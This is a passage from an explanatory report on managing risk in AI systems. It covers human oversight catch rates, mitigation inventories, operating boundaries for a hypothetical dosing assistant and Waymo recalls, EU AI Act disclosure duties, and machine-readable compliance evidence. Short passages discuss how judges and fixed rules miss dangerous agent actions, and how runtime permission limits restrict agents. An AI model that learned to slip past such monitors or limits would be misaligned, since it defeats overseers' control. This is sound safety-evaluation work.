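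False alarms, by contrast, tend to increase with each added layer, because a good answer must pass every one. Two filters that each wrongly block 5% of good answers will together block almost 10% if their mistakes are independent. The team should therefore rerun its test on routine questions whenever it adds a layer.

### Human oversight as a mitigation

Yang's judges could also refer an action to a person, and one judge did so for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether those referrals counted as catches or misses, and Yang had no data on what a human reviewer would have done with them.

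Human review is a mitigation like any other, and reviewers have a miss rate, but risk registers often treat "a human reviews the output" as sufficient. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers that measured something close to this rate. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The mark was always wrong, because some exercises deserved 8 and the others 2. About half the teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI system had. The teachers then gave the mark they thought fair.

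When the mark was too harsh and was labelled as a colleague's, the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 points from the fair one on average. When it was labelled as an AI's, the gap was 0.3 points (22%) larger. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

The 1.4 points may matter more than the 22% to someone assessing oversight. The original error was three points, so nearly half of it remained after a check by experts who had the correct answers in front of them. Real reviewers seldom have such a list, and they are often tired or in a hurry. But the teachers were answering a survey about an invented pupil, and some might have taken more care with one of their own. Goulas and colleagues say that time pressure and ambiguity could make people more or less dependent on the AI.

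*From model failure to system harm*, a review of safety in healthcare AI, cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased AI reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this effect. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people who reviewed court judgments with AI help also tended to rely too much on its wrong recommendations, though the differences were small.

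Oversight worked better in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of a medical model called AMIE. Cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified these, and the combination of cardiologist and model produced fewer errors overall. In recruitment, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters' choices from an AI's recommendations were fairer to women and men than the recommendations alone.

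Because these results are so mixed, a team can't rely on a figure from someone else's study. There are also few figures from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most of the literature is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment says that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

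The team can start by writing down what the overseer is supposed to catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) has a template for recording an oversight task's purpose, goals and risks. Its example is an AI that evaluates job interviews and may misjudge applicants when the sound is poor or English isn't their first language. The overseer should detect these errors for both individual applicants and whole groups. The risk listed for the oversight itself is that the overseer misses errors because there are too many applicants and too little time.

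The dosing team can then measure how many errors the on-call pharmacists catch by planting 100 wrong answers in their queue over a month of normal shifts, with a safeguard that stops any of them reaching a doctor. If the pharmacists catch 60, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 50% to 70%. The team should also count how often the pharmacists change a correct answer to a wrong one. A 60% catch rate is useful, but a team that had entered "pharmacist review" as the mitigation and assumed near-perfect checking would have badly underestimated the risk.

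### What is known about 831 mitigations

Researchers have at least tested human oversight in experiments. For most of the measures that AI companies and governments recommend, evidence that they work is harder to find.

The broadest inventory comes from Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a project led from MIT. They collected 831 mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and a Californian bill, and sorted them into four categories:

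| Category | Mitigations | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing, data governance, monitoring after release |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management, board oversight, protection for whistleblowers |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Documentation, risk disclosure, incident reports |
| Technical and security | 101 | Protecting the model from theft, limiting its behaviour, filtering content |
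| Not classified | 16 | "Safety culture", avoiding hype |

Only 101 of the 831 mitigations (12%) act directly on the system or its security. Most of the others affect the people and organisations around it, so their effect on a particular harm is indirect and difficult to measure. Testing and auditing is the largest group, with 127 entries. A test can find a fault, but it lowers the risk only if somebody fixes the fault or stops the release, so a risk whose only recorded mitigation is a test may not be mitigated.

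Many of the 831 mitigations don't specify which risk they address, and four of the 13 documents don't connect mitigations to risks at all. Without that connection, nobody can test whether a mitigation works, because the tester doesn't know which harm to count.

Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate the mitigations' effectiveness, cost or interactions, so their inventory doesn't show how many of the 831 mitigations have been tested. Broader reviews suggest the evidence is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how much mitigations reduce real-world risks as an evidence gap, and calls for more research on how robust safeguards are in practice. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that technical safeguards can reduce specific vulnerabilities, but sophisticated actors can get around them and their overall effectiveness remains uncertain.

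An entry in a published framework is therefore a reason to consider a mitigation, but it isn't evidence that the mitigation works. The team has to supply that evidence for its own system or leave the risk estimate unchanged.

### Judging what remains

Once the team has evidence for its mitigations, it estimates each risk again and compares the result with the criteria it set beforehand. The AI Act requires that providers judge the residual risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

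The second judgement is necessary because acceptable risks can add up. Suppose the dosing company accepts any risk that would seriously injure a patient no more than once in ten years. If all 40 risks on its list are at that limit, the assistant could seriously injure four patients a year.

Mitigations can also compete for the same resource. The filter, the rule about conflicting guidelines and the rule about bleeding patients all send questions to the on-call pharmacist. The analysis of each hazard assumes that the pharmacist answers within minutes. If all three produce calls on the same busy night, that assumption fails for all of them at once, and no single row of the record shows this. To judge the whole system, reviewers have to consider such combinations and the assistant's benefits as well as the list of remaining risks.

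CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft European standard written to support the AI Act. Like ISO 14971, it requires criteria for acceptable risk but lets the provider set the acceptable level. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, top management must set the policy on which the criteria are based, including guidelines for the overall residual risk. The people authorised by the risk management plan then accept or reject the residual risk, and the record should link their decision to the estimate they saw.

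According to BSI, if a device's risk is still unacceptable after mitigation and further controls aren't practicable, the manufacturer may gather data and literature to find out whether the benefits outweigh the risk. If they don't, it can change the device or restrict its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If neither solves the problem, it has to abandon development.

The record of such a case should include the mitigations the team tried or rejected and why, the last estimate of the risk, and the decision. Without these, the next team may repeat the failed attempts or, worse, assume that nobody noticed the risk. A provider that records only what the AI Act's risk management rule covers could leave such cases out, because the rule applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

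The dosing assistant's hardest risk might be errors in children's doses, which depend on weight. Suppose the team tries a second filter and a mandatory weight field, but the error rate is still too high. The assistant also has little benefit on children's wards, which already have specialist pharmacists, so the company excludes children from the intended use. Stating this only in the manual would have the same weaknesses as any other warning, so the company also blocks accounts on those wards and makes the assistant refuse when a doctor enters an age under 18. Testers check that both controls work.

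## Stating limitations and safe operating boundaries

The exclusion of children was the dosing assistant's first firm limit. Together, its limits form its *operating boundary*, the set of users, inputs, environments and uses for which the evidence supports safe operation. Few doctors will read the company's risk records, so the boundary has to be clear to a doctor in a hurry.

### Where an automated vehicle may drive

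Makers of automated vehicles call this boundary the *operational design domain*, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes the standard definition from the engineering association SAE: the operating conditions under which a driving system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include the weather, area, time of day, and type of road and traffic. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives itself only in a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

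Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* gives two main sources for the limits. The vehicle may not perceive its surroundings well enough, for instance when bright sunlight hits its cameras at an angle. Or it may not be able to act reliably, for instance because it takes longer to stop on ice. Once the manufacturer has defined the operating conditions, it has to show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or through its own manoeuvre. If it can't show this, it may need to narrow the conditions.

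An operational design domain (ODD) also has to cover how conditions combine. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a list of parameters and their ranges from a description of how the parameters affect each other. If a car is safe at 70 mph on a dry road but only at 30 mph on a wet one, a list of separate ranges would still permit 70 mph on a wet road.

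### Extending the idea beyond cars

Other industries are adopting the concept. Christensen and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies it to any AI-based system in aviation. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a 2025 German specification does the same for AI on the railways, and argues that every AI application would benefit from a defined domain. It says that leaving the domain is similar to data drift, a problem familiar to data scientists in which the inputs gradually stop resembling the data used to evaluate the model.

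Khlaaf proposed a version for AI systems in general, with five categories. The right-hand column applies them to the dosing assistant.

| Category | What it covers | Dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Drug doses for hospital patients |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses the system, checks it or supplies its data, and the people it affects | Doctors, on-call pharmacists, patients |
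| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or an interface | The guideline library, the typed question |
| Protected characteristics | Age, sex, disability, race, language and so on | Age, pregnancy |
| Assets | Data, equipment, staff and money at risk | Patient records, pharmacists' time |

Assessors work through the categories and consider which hazards arise from combinations of them. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a company trains a skin cancer classifier on data that under-represents some groups, and a doctor uses it on a patient who isn't white. By considering the health domain, the training data and race together, assessors can identify the specific harm that the classifier is more likely to miss a cancer.

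Khlaaf's operational design domain (ODD) is broader than the car industry's. A driver can tell whether it is dark, but a doctor can't use a category such as "vector: training data" to tell whether a question is within the boundary. The categories are most useful for deciding which conditions to test, and the team still has to turn the test results into limits that a user can recognise.

### From test results to a boundary

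The team first labels every test with the conditions it covers. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) proposes a machine-readable format for the operating domain that makes it easier to link tests to conditions. The team then splits the results by condition. If the system misses its threshold in a condition, or there are too few tests to tell, the team excludes that condition from the operating domain or adds a safeguard.

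*A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (2025) reports tests of an autonomous off-road vehicle at different times of day and in different weather. None of the tests in the evening or at night met all the requirements, mainly because the vehicle perceived its surroundings poorly. The weather made little difference, although the vehicle was slightly less reliable in snow. These results support limiting the vehicle to daylight. For snow, the paper recommends "extra caution", which is too vague for an operator to follow or a tester to check. A maximum speed would be better, provided the team tests the vehicle in snow at that speed.

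Suppose the dosing company requires that no more than 1% of answers contain a wrong dose, and that the 95% upper limit on the failure rate also be no more than 1%. From its list of hazards, the team chooses four conditions that might cause failures. Each test patient has at most one of them.

| Condition | Tests | Wrong doses | Failure rate | Upper limit | Resulting boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
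| Adults with none of the conditions below | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | Allowed |
| Reduced kidney function | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 3.8% | Excluded; the pharmacist works out the dose |
| More than ten regular drugs | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 1.5% | Excluded until a larger test |
| Pregnancy | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% | Excluded until a larger test |
| Photographed prescriptions | 0 | None | Unknown | Unknown | Excluded; photo uploads switched off |
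| All tests | 4,140 | 24 | 0.6% | 0.8% | |

The assistant passes overall, but breaking down the results shows that it gives a wrong dose to one in 40 patients with reduced kidney function, who are among those most likely to be harmed by one.

Pregnancy has the lowest failure rate in the table, but 40 tests without a failure are weak evidence. The team would need 299 such tests to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1%. For patients on more than ten drugs, the failure rate is below the threshold but its upper limit is above it, so the team plans a new test with a fixed number of questions.

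More testing won't show that the assistant meets the 1% threshold for patients with reduced kidney function, because its true failure rate for them is almost certainly higher. The team considers letting the assistant answer and having a pharmacist check each dose. If pharmacists catch 60% of wrong doses, as in the earlier example, six of the 15 errors in 600 tests would still get through. That is a rate of exactly 1%, with an upper limit well above the threshold. The team therefore excludes these patients, and the assistant passes their questions to the pharmacist without suggesting a dose.

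If the company later allows both pregnant patients and patients on more than ten drugs, it will need a separate test for pregnant patients on more than ten drugs. Passing separate tests for each group doesn't show that the system is safe for patients in both.

The next task is to write the limit precisely. "Use with caution in patients with impaired kidneys" leaves every doctor to decide what counts as impaired. A better version is "The assistant does not give doses for patients whose eGFR is below 60, or who have had no eGFR result in the past three months." The eGFR is a routine blood measure of kidney function, so the doctor can check it on the chart. The eGFR cutoff has to match the one the testers used to sort the patients. If they counted kidney function as reduced only below 45, some patients with an eGFR between 45 and 60 are in the first row, and the 15 errors are not evidence about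 them.

Engineers don't always know in advance where performance will drop. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) refines the limits of an ODD with decision trees, which search operational or simulation data for the values that best separate safe outcomes from unsafe ones. This can reveal a limit nobody had thought of, but the team is then drawing the boundary after seeing the results. If it searches 50 possible conditions and excludes the worst few, the remaining results will look better partly by luck, so the team should confirm the new boundary with fresh tests.

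A boundary can also have the wrong shape. Christensen and colleagues warn that a simple outline drawn around the data may enclose conditions outside the true domain. For example, if test flights cover every altitude at low speed and every speed at high altitude, a straight-edged outline around them also includes medium speeds at medium altitudes, which no flight tested.

### Acceptable, unacceptable and untested

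Documents often describe an operating condition with a phrase such as "limited performance" or "not recommended" without making clear whether the system failed its tests under that condition or was never tested there. Users should avoid the condition for now in either case, but the provider has to fix the system if it failed and test it if it was never tested.

| Status | Example statement |
|---|---|
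| Tested and acceptable | "In 3,000 test questions about adults with none of the exclusions below, the assistant gave six wrong doses." |
| Tested and unacceptable | "Do not use for patients whose eGFR is below 60. In 600 test questions, the assistant gave 15 wrong doses." |
| Not tested | "We have not tested photographed prescriptions, so we do not know how often the assistant would misread them." |

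Pregnant patients and patients on more than ten drugs don't fit neatly into any row. For the user, they belong with the untested conditions because the team can't yet say whether the assistant meets its threshold for these patients. The statement should still give the number of tests. Otherwise, a doctor who hears about 40 perfect answers may conclude that the company is being overcautious.

Providers can also easily leave an untested condition out of the manual. If the manual doesn't mention photographs, a doctor who finds that the assistant accepts them will probably assume that they work. No provider can list everything it hasn't tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly points out that it is impossible to list every driving situation. The manual should therefore list what the tests covered, state that everything else is untested, and name the untested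 uses people are most likely to try.

### What the AI Act requires providers to disclose

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires information about limitations in two places. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers the instructions for use, which go to *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's text, covers the technical documentation, which the provider also has to draw up. The main items overlap:

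| Topic | Instructions for use, Article 13(3) | Technical documentation, Annex IV point 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tested and expected level, how the provider measured it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | The overall level expected for the intended purpose |
| Specific groups | Performance for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, "when appropriate" | Degrees of accuracy for those people or groups |
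| Risks | Known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Foreseeable unintended outcomes, and sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights and of discrimination |
| Input data | Specifications, "when appropriate" | Specifications, "as appropriate" |
| Human oversight | The measures, including help with interpreting outputs | The measures needed, including help with interpreting outputs |

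A provider with a good traceability record already has most of this information. Accuracy for specific groups comes from the results split by group, so the dosing company can't rely on its overall failure rate of 0.6% when it knows the rate is 2.5% for patients with reduced kidney function. The provider can identify foreseeable unintended outcomes from its hazard list and from observing real use, such as the old printouts beside the drug cabinet or the filter that withholds a correct dose from a cancer patient.

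Neither provision expressly requires a list of untested conditions. But Article 13 requires the instructions to be "complete", and a non-binding guide from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), implies that deployers need this information. The guide says one purpose of disclosing accuracy is to confirm that the provider's scope of use fits what the user wants the system for. A hospital with a large maternity unit can't check that fit unless it knows that the tests included only 40 questions about pregnant patients.

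Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by existing EU product laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

### Two descriptions of one fault

In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. A Waymo spokesperson said the company had found "an area of improvement" in how its cars deal with flooded lanes on faster roads (The Next Web, 2026). Readers learn from this where the problem occurs, but not what the car does wrong. It might fail to see the water, brake too late or stop in a dangerous place.

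Waymo described the same fault much better in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its filing with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA. On higher-speed roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross, and entering the water can cause a loss of control. This statement gives the condition, the behaviour and the possible harm, so a tester could write a test from it and an operator would know to keep the cars off fast roads that might flood.

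The comparison is a little unfair, because the spokesperson was talking to the press and the filing is a legal document. The filing gives the speed limit at the site of the incident, 40 mph, but doesn't define "higher-speed" or specify how great the risk of flooding must be before Waymo keeps its cars away. Waymo owns all 3,791 affected vehicles and can apply its own limits centrally, but a hospital or a car owner who had to apply a limit like this would need those numbers.

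### Enforcing the boundary in use

A written limit only helps if somebody reads it and remembers it, so the software should enforce as much of the boundary as possible.

The most dependable method is to use *permission limits*, which remove the system's ability to cross the boundary. The dosing assistant can't misread a photograph if it has no way to receive one. Waymo's interim remedy for the flooding fault took a partly similar approach, using map changes and weather-related controls to keep the cars away from fast roads with an elevated risk of flooding. This relies less on each car's response to water, but it depends on Waymo identifying the risky roads in time.

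*Input checks* compare each request with the written limits. Before the assistant answers, a short program can check that the patient is an adult and has a recent eGFR of at least 60. If either value is missing, the program should treat the patient as outside the boundary. The program will apply the rule correctly every time, but it can't detect when the doctor has opened the wrong patient's record.

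Some limits don't correspond to any single value that a program can check. For these, developers use *detectors of unfamiliar inputs*, which measure how closely a new case resembles those in the system's domain. In the method that Christensen and colleagues propose, each recorded condition gives the new case a similarity score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The combined score is

1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*ₙ)

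where *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the separate scores. If only two recorded conditions are at all close, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The case counts as inside the domain if this reaches a threshold.

The developer chooses what share of legitimate cases the detector may wrongly exclude, then calibrates the threshold on held-out examples. The method also adjusts the scores until every known example from outside the domain falls below the threshold. It can't guarantee the same for unrecorded outside cases, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs most needs to catch.

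Suppose doctors ask the dosing assistant 1,000 questions a day, of which 20 are outside its operating boundary. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will block 18 outside questions, miss two and block 49 legitimate ones. Almost three-quarters of its alarms will be false, and doctors may look for ways around it.

These figures are invented, and no typical failure rate can replace them because the rate depends so much on the test cases. The fixed rules in Yang's study, for example, missed about four times as many dangerous actions in one unfamiliar collection as in the main test set. A team should therefore measure its own detector on cases from just outside its boundary as well as on obviously strange ones. A detector also measures how familiar a case is, not whether the assistant handles it safely. Patients with reduced kidney function are familiar after 600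 tests, but the assistant still gets their doses wrong too often.

When a check or detector finds that a case is outside the boundary, the system needs a safe fallback. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes how a vehicle can either continue in a reduced mode or move to a *minimal risk condition*, such as stopping at the side of the road. Similarly, the dosing assistant should give no dose and call the pharmacist. The hand-over has to be safe even if the pharmacist is slow to answer, so the assistant should tell the doctor that it has not checked the dose and that a colleague will call back.

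The person taking over may also need information that the system lacks. In an AESIA example, an AI-controlled insulin pump raises an alarm because a patient's next dose is unusual, although the blood readings are similar to earlier ones. The doctor decides on the dose, reports the problem to the provider and asks the patient about anything the system might not have taken into account.

Detecting the boundary and responding to it are separate steps, and either can fail. In the flood, the Waymo car detected the water but drove on at reduced speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo also recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. The remedy covered both steps. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, new software improved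 the cars' recognition of these zones, gave the zones more priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after further incidents in construction zones, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. We can't calculate a failure rate from these reports because they don't include the number of construction zones the cars handled correctly. But they suggest treating a wider operating boundary as a new claim that needs its own tests, even when the system has operated there before.

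### Whether a general-purpose model can have a boundary

People use the same language model to write poems, check contracts and ask about chest pain, a wider range of tasks than a car performs. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, the scope of the international standard on operational design domains (ODDs), describes a fully autonomous car's domain as "unlimited" because the car can operate everywhere. A general-purpose model's domain seems to be unlimited too. Khlaaf argues that without a defined domain, the number of possible applications makes evaluating such a model's risks intractable.

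Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Similarly, a company can set a boundary for a dosing assistant even if the underlying model can also do unrelated tasks. The tests, the guideline library and the limit on kidney function are all specific to the assistant.

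This works best when one company controls how people reach the model, but even that company may lack information about the model. Punzi and colleagues examine recruitment software built on another provider's general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, the company that builds the recruitment system must ensure that the system complies, but it depends on the model's provider for much of the technical information. The dosing company, for example, may not know how much of the model's training data concerned pregnant patients. It has to find the weak spots through its own tests, and may find them only after a patient has encountered them.

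A provider can also limit what the system may do instead of which questions people may ask. Mirto and colleagues point out that goals such as "use tools safely" depend too much on context to be stated as ordinary software requirements, and recommend "bounded-autonomy contracts" backed by runtime constraints and tests of realistic scenarios. Such a contract might let an office agent read a calendar and draft emails, but require approval before it sends a message, deletes a file or spends money. Developers can't list every request the agent will receive, but they can list its few tools and use ordinary code to block the forbidden ones. A permitted action can still do harm, for instance if a manager approves a misleading draft without reading it.

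Neither approach helps much with a public chatbot that only outputs text. Its provider can't restrict it to one use without removing what makes it popular, and bad medical advice can injure a person who follows it even if the chatbot uses no tools. The provider can still test for specific harms, such as wrong doses of common drugs, and publish the results along with the conditions tested. To be accurate, it would also have to state that nobody has tested the chatbot for most of its other uses.

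## Recording evidence by machine and renewing it after changes

The dosing assistant's operating boundary is based on tests of version 2.3. If the engineers reword its instructions a week later, those tests apply to an outdated version. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, complain that most teams write compliance documents separately from the code that trains the model, so an auditor who asks for proof gets evidence that is six months old. They propose that the software that trains and tests a model also produce the evidence every time it runs.

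### A format borrowed from computer security

A program can only check requirements that it can read. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues use the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a format that the American standards institute NIST developed for computer security. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires it. OSCAL has six types of document:

- a catalog, which is a library of controls;
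- a profile, which selects the controls for one situation, such as credit scoring in the EU;
- a component definition, which describes how a product implements them;
- an assessment plan, which sets out what to test, when and against which criteria;
- assessment results, with values, times and verdicts;
- a plan of action and milestones, which lists the failures still to fix.

A control in these files can be a rule with a number in it, such as a maximum level of bias, so it is closer to a requirement than to a mitigation. The format had no place for much of what an AI audit needs, so Cilla Ugarte and colleagues added 16 properties:

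| Purpose | Added properties |
|---|---|
| What to measure | The measure, the comparison (such as "at least"), the threshold |
| How serious a failure is | Severity, and whether a failure is logged, triggers a warning or stops the run |
| When and how to check | Stage of the life cycle, method, time window, and whether the target is the data, the model or the whole system |
| Where the control comes from | Identifiers for the risk, its treatment, the objective and the policy |
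| Why the limit is defensible | Justification of the threshold, criteria for accepting the remaining risk, record of consultation with stakeholders |

The four identifiers are the trace links. Suppose the approval rate for one sex is 0.65 of the rate for the other, and the minimum is 0.80. The control fails, and a reviewer can follow its treatment identifier to the planned mitigation, reweighting the training data. The risk identifier leads to gender discrimination in credit approval, the objective identifier to the aim of non-discriminatory decisions, and the policy identifier to the American four-fifths rule. The tool checks its results files against NIST's official template, but this tests only their structure, so a control with the wrong risk identifier would pass.

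The system around these files has three layers. In the policy layer, a compliance officer writes the controls in a file that engineers store alongside the model's code. In the evidence layer, seven small programs run during training and record, among other things, which functions the code used, which software packages were installed and what data went in. In the enforcement layer, another program calculates each measure and compares it with the threshold, then either logs the result, issues a warning or stops the run. If a control fails, the program also creates a risk entry and adds an item to the plan of action. The developer only has to add two commands to the training script.

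### The credit-scoring run

The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants and checked five controls. The first three measure the training data and the last two the trained model.

| Stage | Control | Value | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Size of the smaller class of outcome divided by the larger | 0.429 | Minimum 0.20 | Pass |
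| Before training | Ratio between the sexes | 0.818 | Minimum 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Ratio between age groups | 0.286 | Minimum 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | Minimum 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Difference between the sexes in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Maximum 0.10 | Pass |

The age failure produced an open item in the plan of action and a risk entry with the measure, value and limit. If that control had been set to stop the run, there would have been no trained model to test.

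As a mitigation, the team gave each applicant a weight, so that sex and credit record would be unrelated in the weighted data:

weight = P(sex) × P(record) ÷ P(sex and record)

Based on the published rates, about 31% of applicants are women, and about 30% of all applicants have a bad credit record. If sex and credit record were unrelated, 9.3% of applicants would be women with a bad record. The actual figure is about 10.9%, so each of these women gets a weight of 9.3 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.85. The weights don't depend on age, so the age disparity remained.

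The run also shows that an orderly record can contain errors. The table gives the ratio between the sexes as 0.818, which passes. The more detailed breakdown gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787, which fails. The article doesn't explain the difference. In its sample policy file, failing this control stops the run, so which figure is used determines whether the model gets trained.

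Another problem with the breakdown is that none of the 16 properties records whether the program counts good or bad credit records, and the same data can pass or fail depending on that choice. The breakdown's rates for women and men are both close to 30%, so they almost certainly count bad records, which 300 of the dataset's 1,000 applicants have. The rates of good records would be 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men, a ratio of 0.897, which passes comfortably.

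The thresholds are also questionable. The sample file cites the four-fifths rule for the 0.80 threshold for sex, but the article gives no reason for allowing 0.50 for age. An age ratio of 0.60 would pass, although the same ratio between men and women would fail. A lender might be able to defend a lower limit for age, for example because young people have had less time to build a credit record. One of the added properties is meant for such an explanation. The accuracy limit is even weaker. A program that approved everyone would be right about 70% of the time and would treat men and women identically, so it would roughly meet both of the controls on the trained model.

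Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report that reweighting reduced the difference between the sexes to 0.012, but they don't give the difference without reweighting, so readers can't tell how much the mitigation reduced it. Their second trial, on software that outlines organs in CT scans, produced 37 measurements, but they don't report the values. They haven't tried the method on language models. The lead author founded the company that develops the tool, which the article discloses. The code is open, so others can repeat the credit run and find out which ratio is right.

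### Other machine-readable records

OSCAL files are meant for engineers and auditors. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) describes a format for a wider readership. An AI Card summarises one use of an AI system, with its context and risks, on a sheet that non-specialists can read. Each card also has a machine-readable version built on an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines terms such as "risk" and "consequence" and how they relate. Two companies that use the same ontology can exchange records without first agreeing on definitions. An AI Card is only a summary, so it cannot stop a training run.

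*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) offers an ontology of the assurance process. It links a regulation to a claim, then to risks and policies, controls, evidence and an audit, whose findings go back to management. If a control fails, the claim that depends on it fails too. The framework reduces each piece of evidence to success or failure and combines the results into a verdict for a system or a whole organisation. This gives a quick overview but discards the margin by which a control passed, and the credit run shows how much can depend on a margin of 0.018. Lupo and colleagues compared their framework with 13 existing ones and gave it the top rating, on a benchmark they had designed.

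### Language models that look for missing links

Many companies already have years of requirements, code and tests with few links between them. Three recent studies measured how well language models can find the missing links. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a requirement and a project's entire code, and asked which files implement the requirement. In one variant, two copies of the model argued for and against each link and a third decided. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) linked several kinds of document, including tests and regulations. In *TVR*, Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a car-industry partner's requirements for fault codes.

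| Study | Links | Share of true links found | Share of proposed links that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, single pass | Requirement to code | 80.9% | 17.8% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, debate | Requirement to code | 71.0% | 24.5% |
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Use case to test | 93% | 58% |
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Requirement to regulation | 84% | 41% |
| Niu and colleagues | High-level to detailed requirement | Not measured | 85.5% |

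All three studies used models that are more than a year old. Current models may well do better, but the older ones' results were already useful as suggestions. On a tourism project with 6,728 possible links, the single pass proposed 1,141, of which 269 were right and 872 wrong, and it missed 39 correct links. At two minutes per link, checking the proposals would take 38 hours, compared with 224 hours for checking every possible link.

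Niu and colleagues' tool proposed 502 missing links, and 73 were wrong, all because the model had matched a message that triggers a check instead of the message that the requirement was about. A reviewer who knows about this error can look for it. Nobody checked the 1,417 pairs that the tool rejected, so the number of links it missed is unknown.

The same tool also checked 2,132 existing links, with an accuracy of 98.87%. A tool that approved every link would have scored 90%, because about nine in ten were correct. The published scores imply that this tool caught 190 of the 204 wrong links. When the wording of the requirements differed from the examples it had been given, accuracy fell only to 97.13%, but the share of wrong links it caught fell from 93% to 75%.

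Some apparent errors in the links a model produces are actually gaps in the answer key. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* tested a model on 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the official STPA handbook, and several of the links marked false were real ones that the handbook had left out. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) found that a model can also invent "phantom" links to code that was not in the files it had received.

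Whether a missed link is worse than a false one depends on what the link is for. Researchers in this field usually treat missed links as worse, assuming that a person will remove the false ones. If the dosing team is deciding which tests to repeat after a change, a missed link could leave a fault undiscovered, while a false link only adds an unnecessary test. For finding untested risks, a false link is worse because it makes an untested requirement look tested. A missed link only puts a tested requirement on the list of gaps, where someone will soon notice the mistake. A team should therefore never count a machine-proposed link towards its coverage until a person has read the test.

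Language models can also draft whole assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptable. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) reports on 70 such drafts, in which 307 of the 356 items of evidence (86.2%) cited a document. This figure measures only whether a citation exists, not whether the document supports the point. The other 49 items may be more useful, because each marks a place where the company might have no evidence.

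### Tying evidence to one exact system

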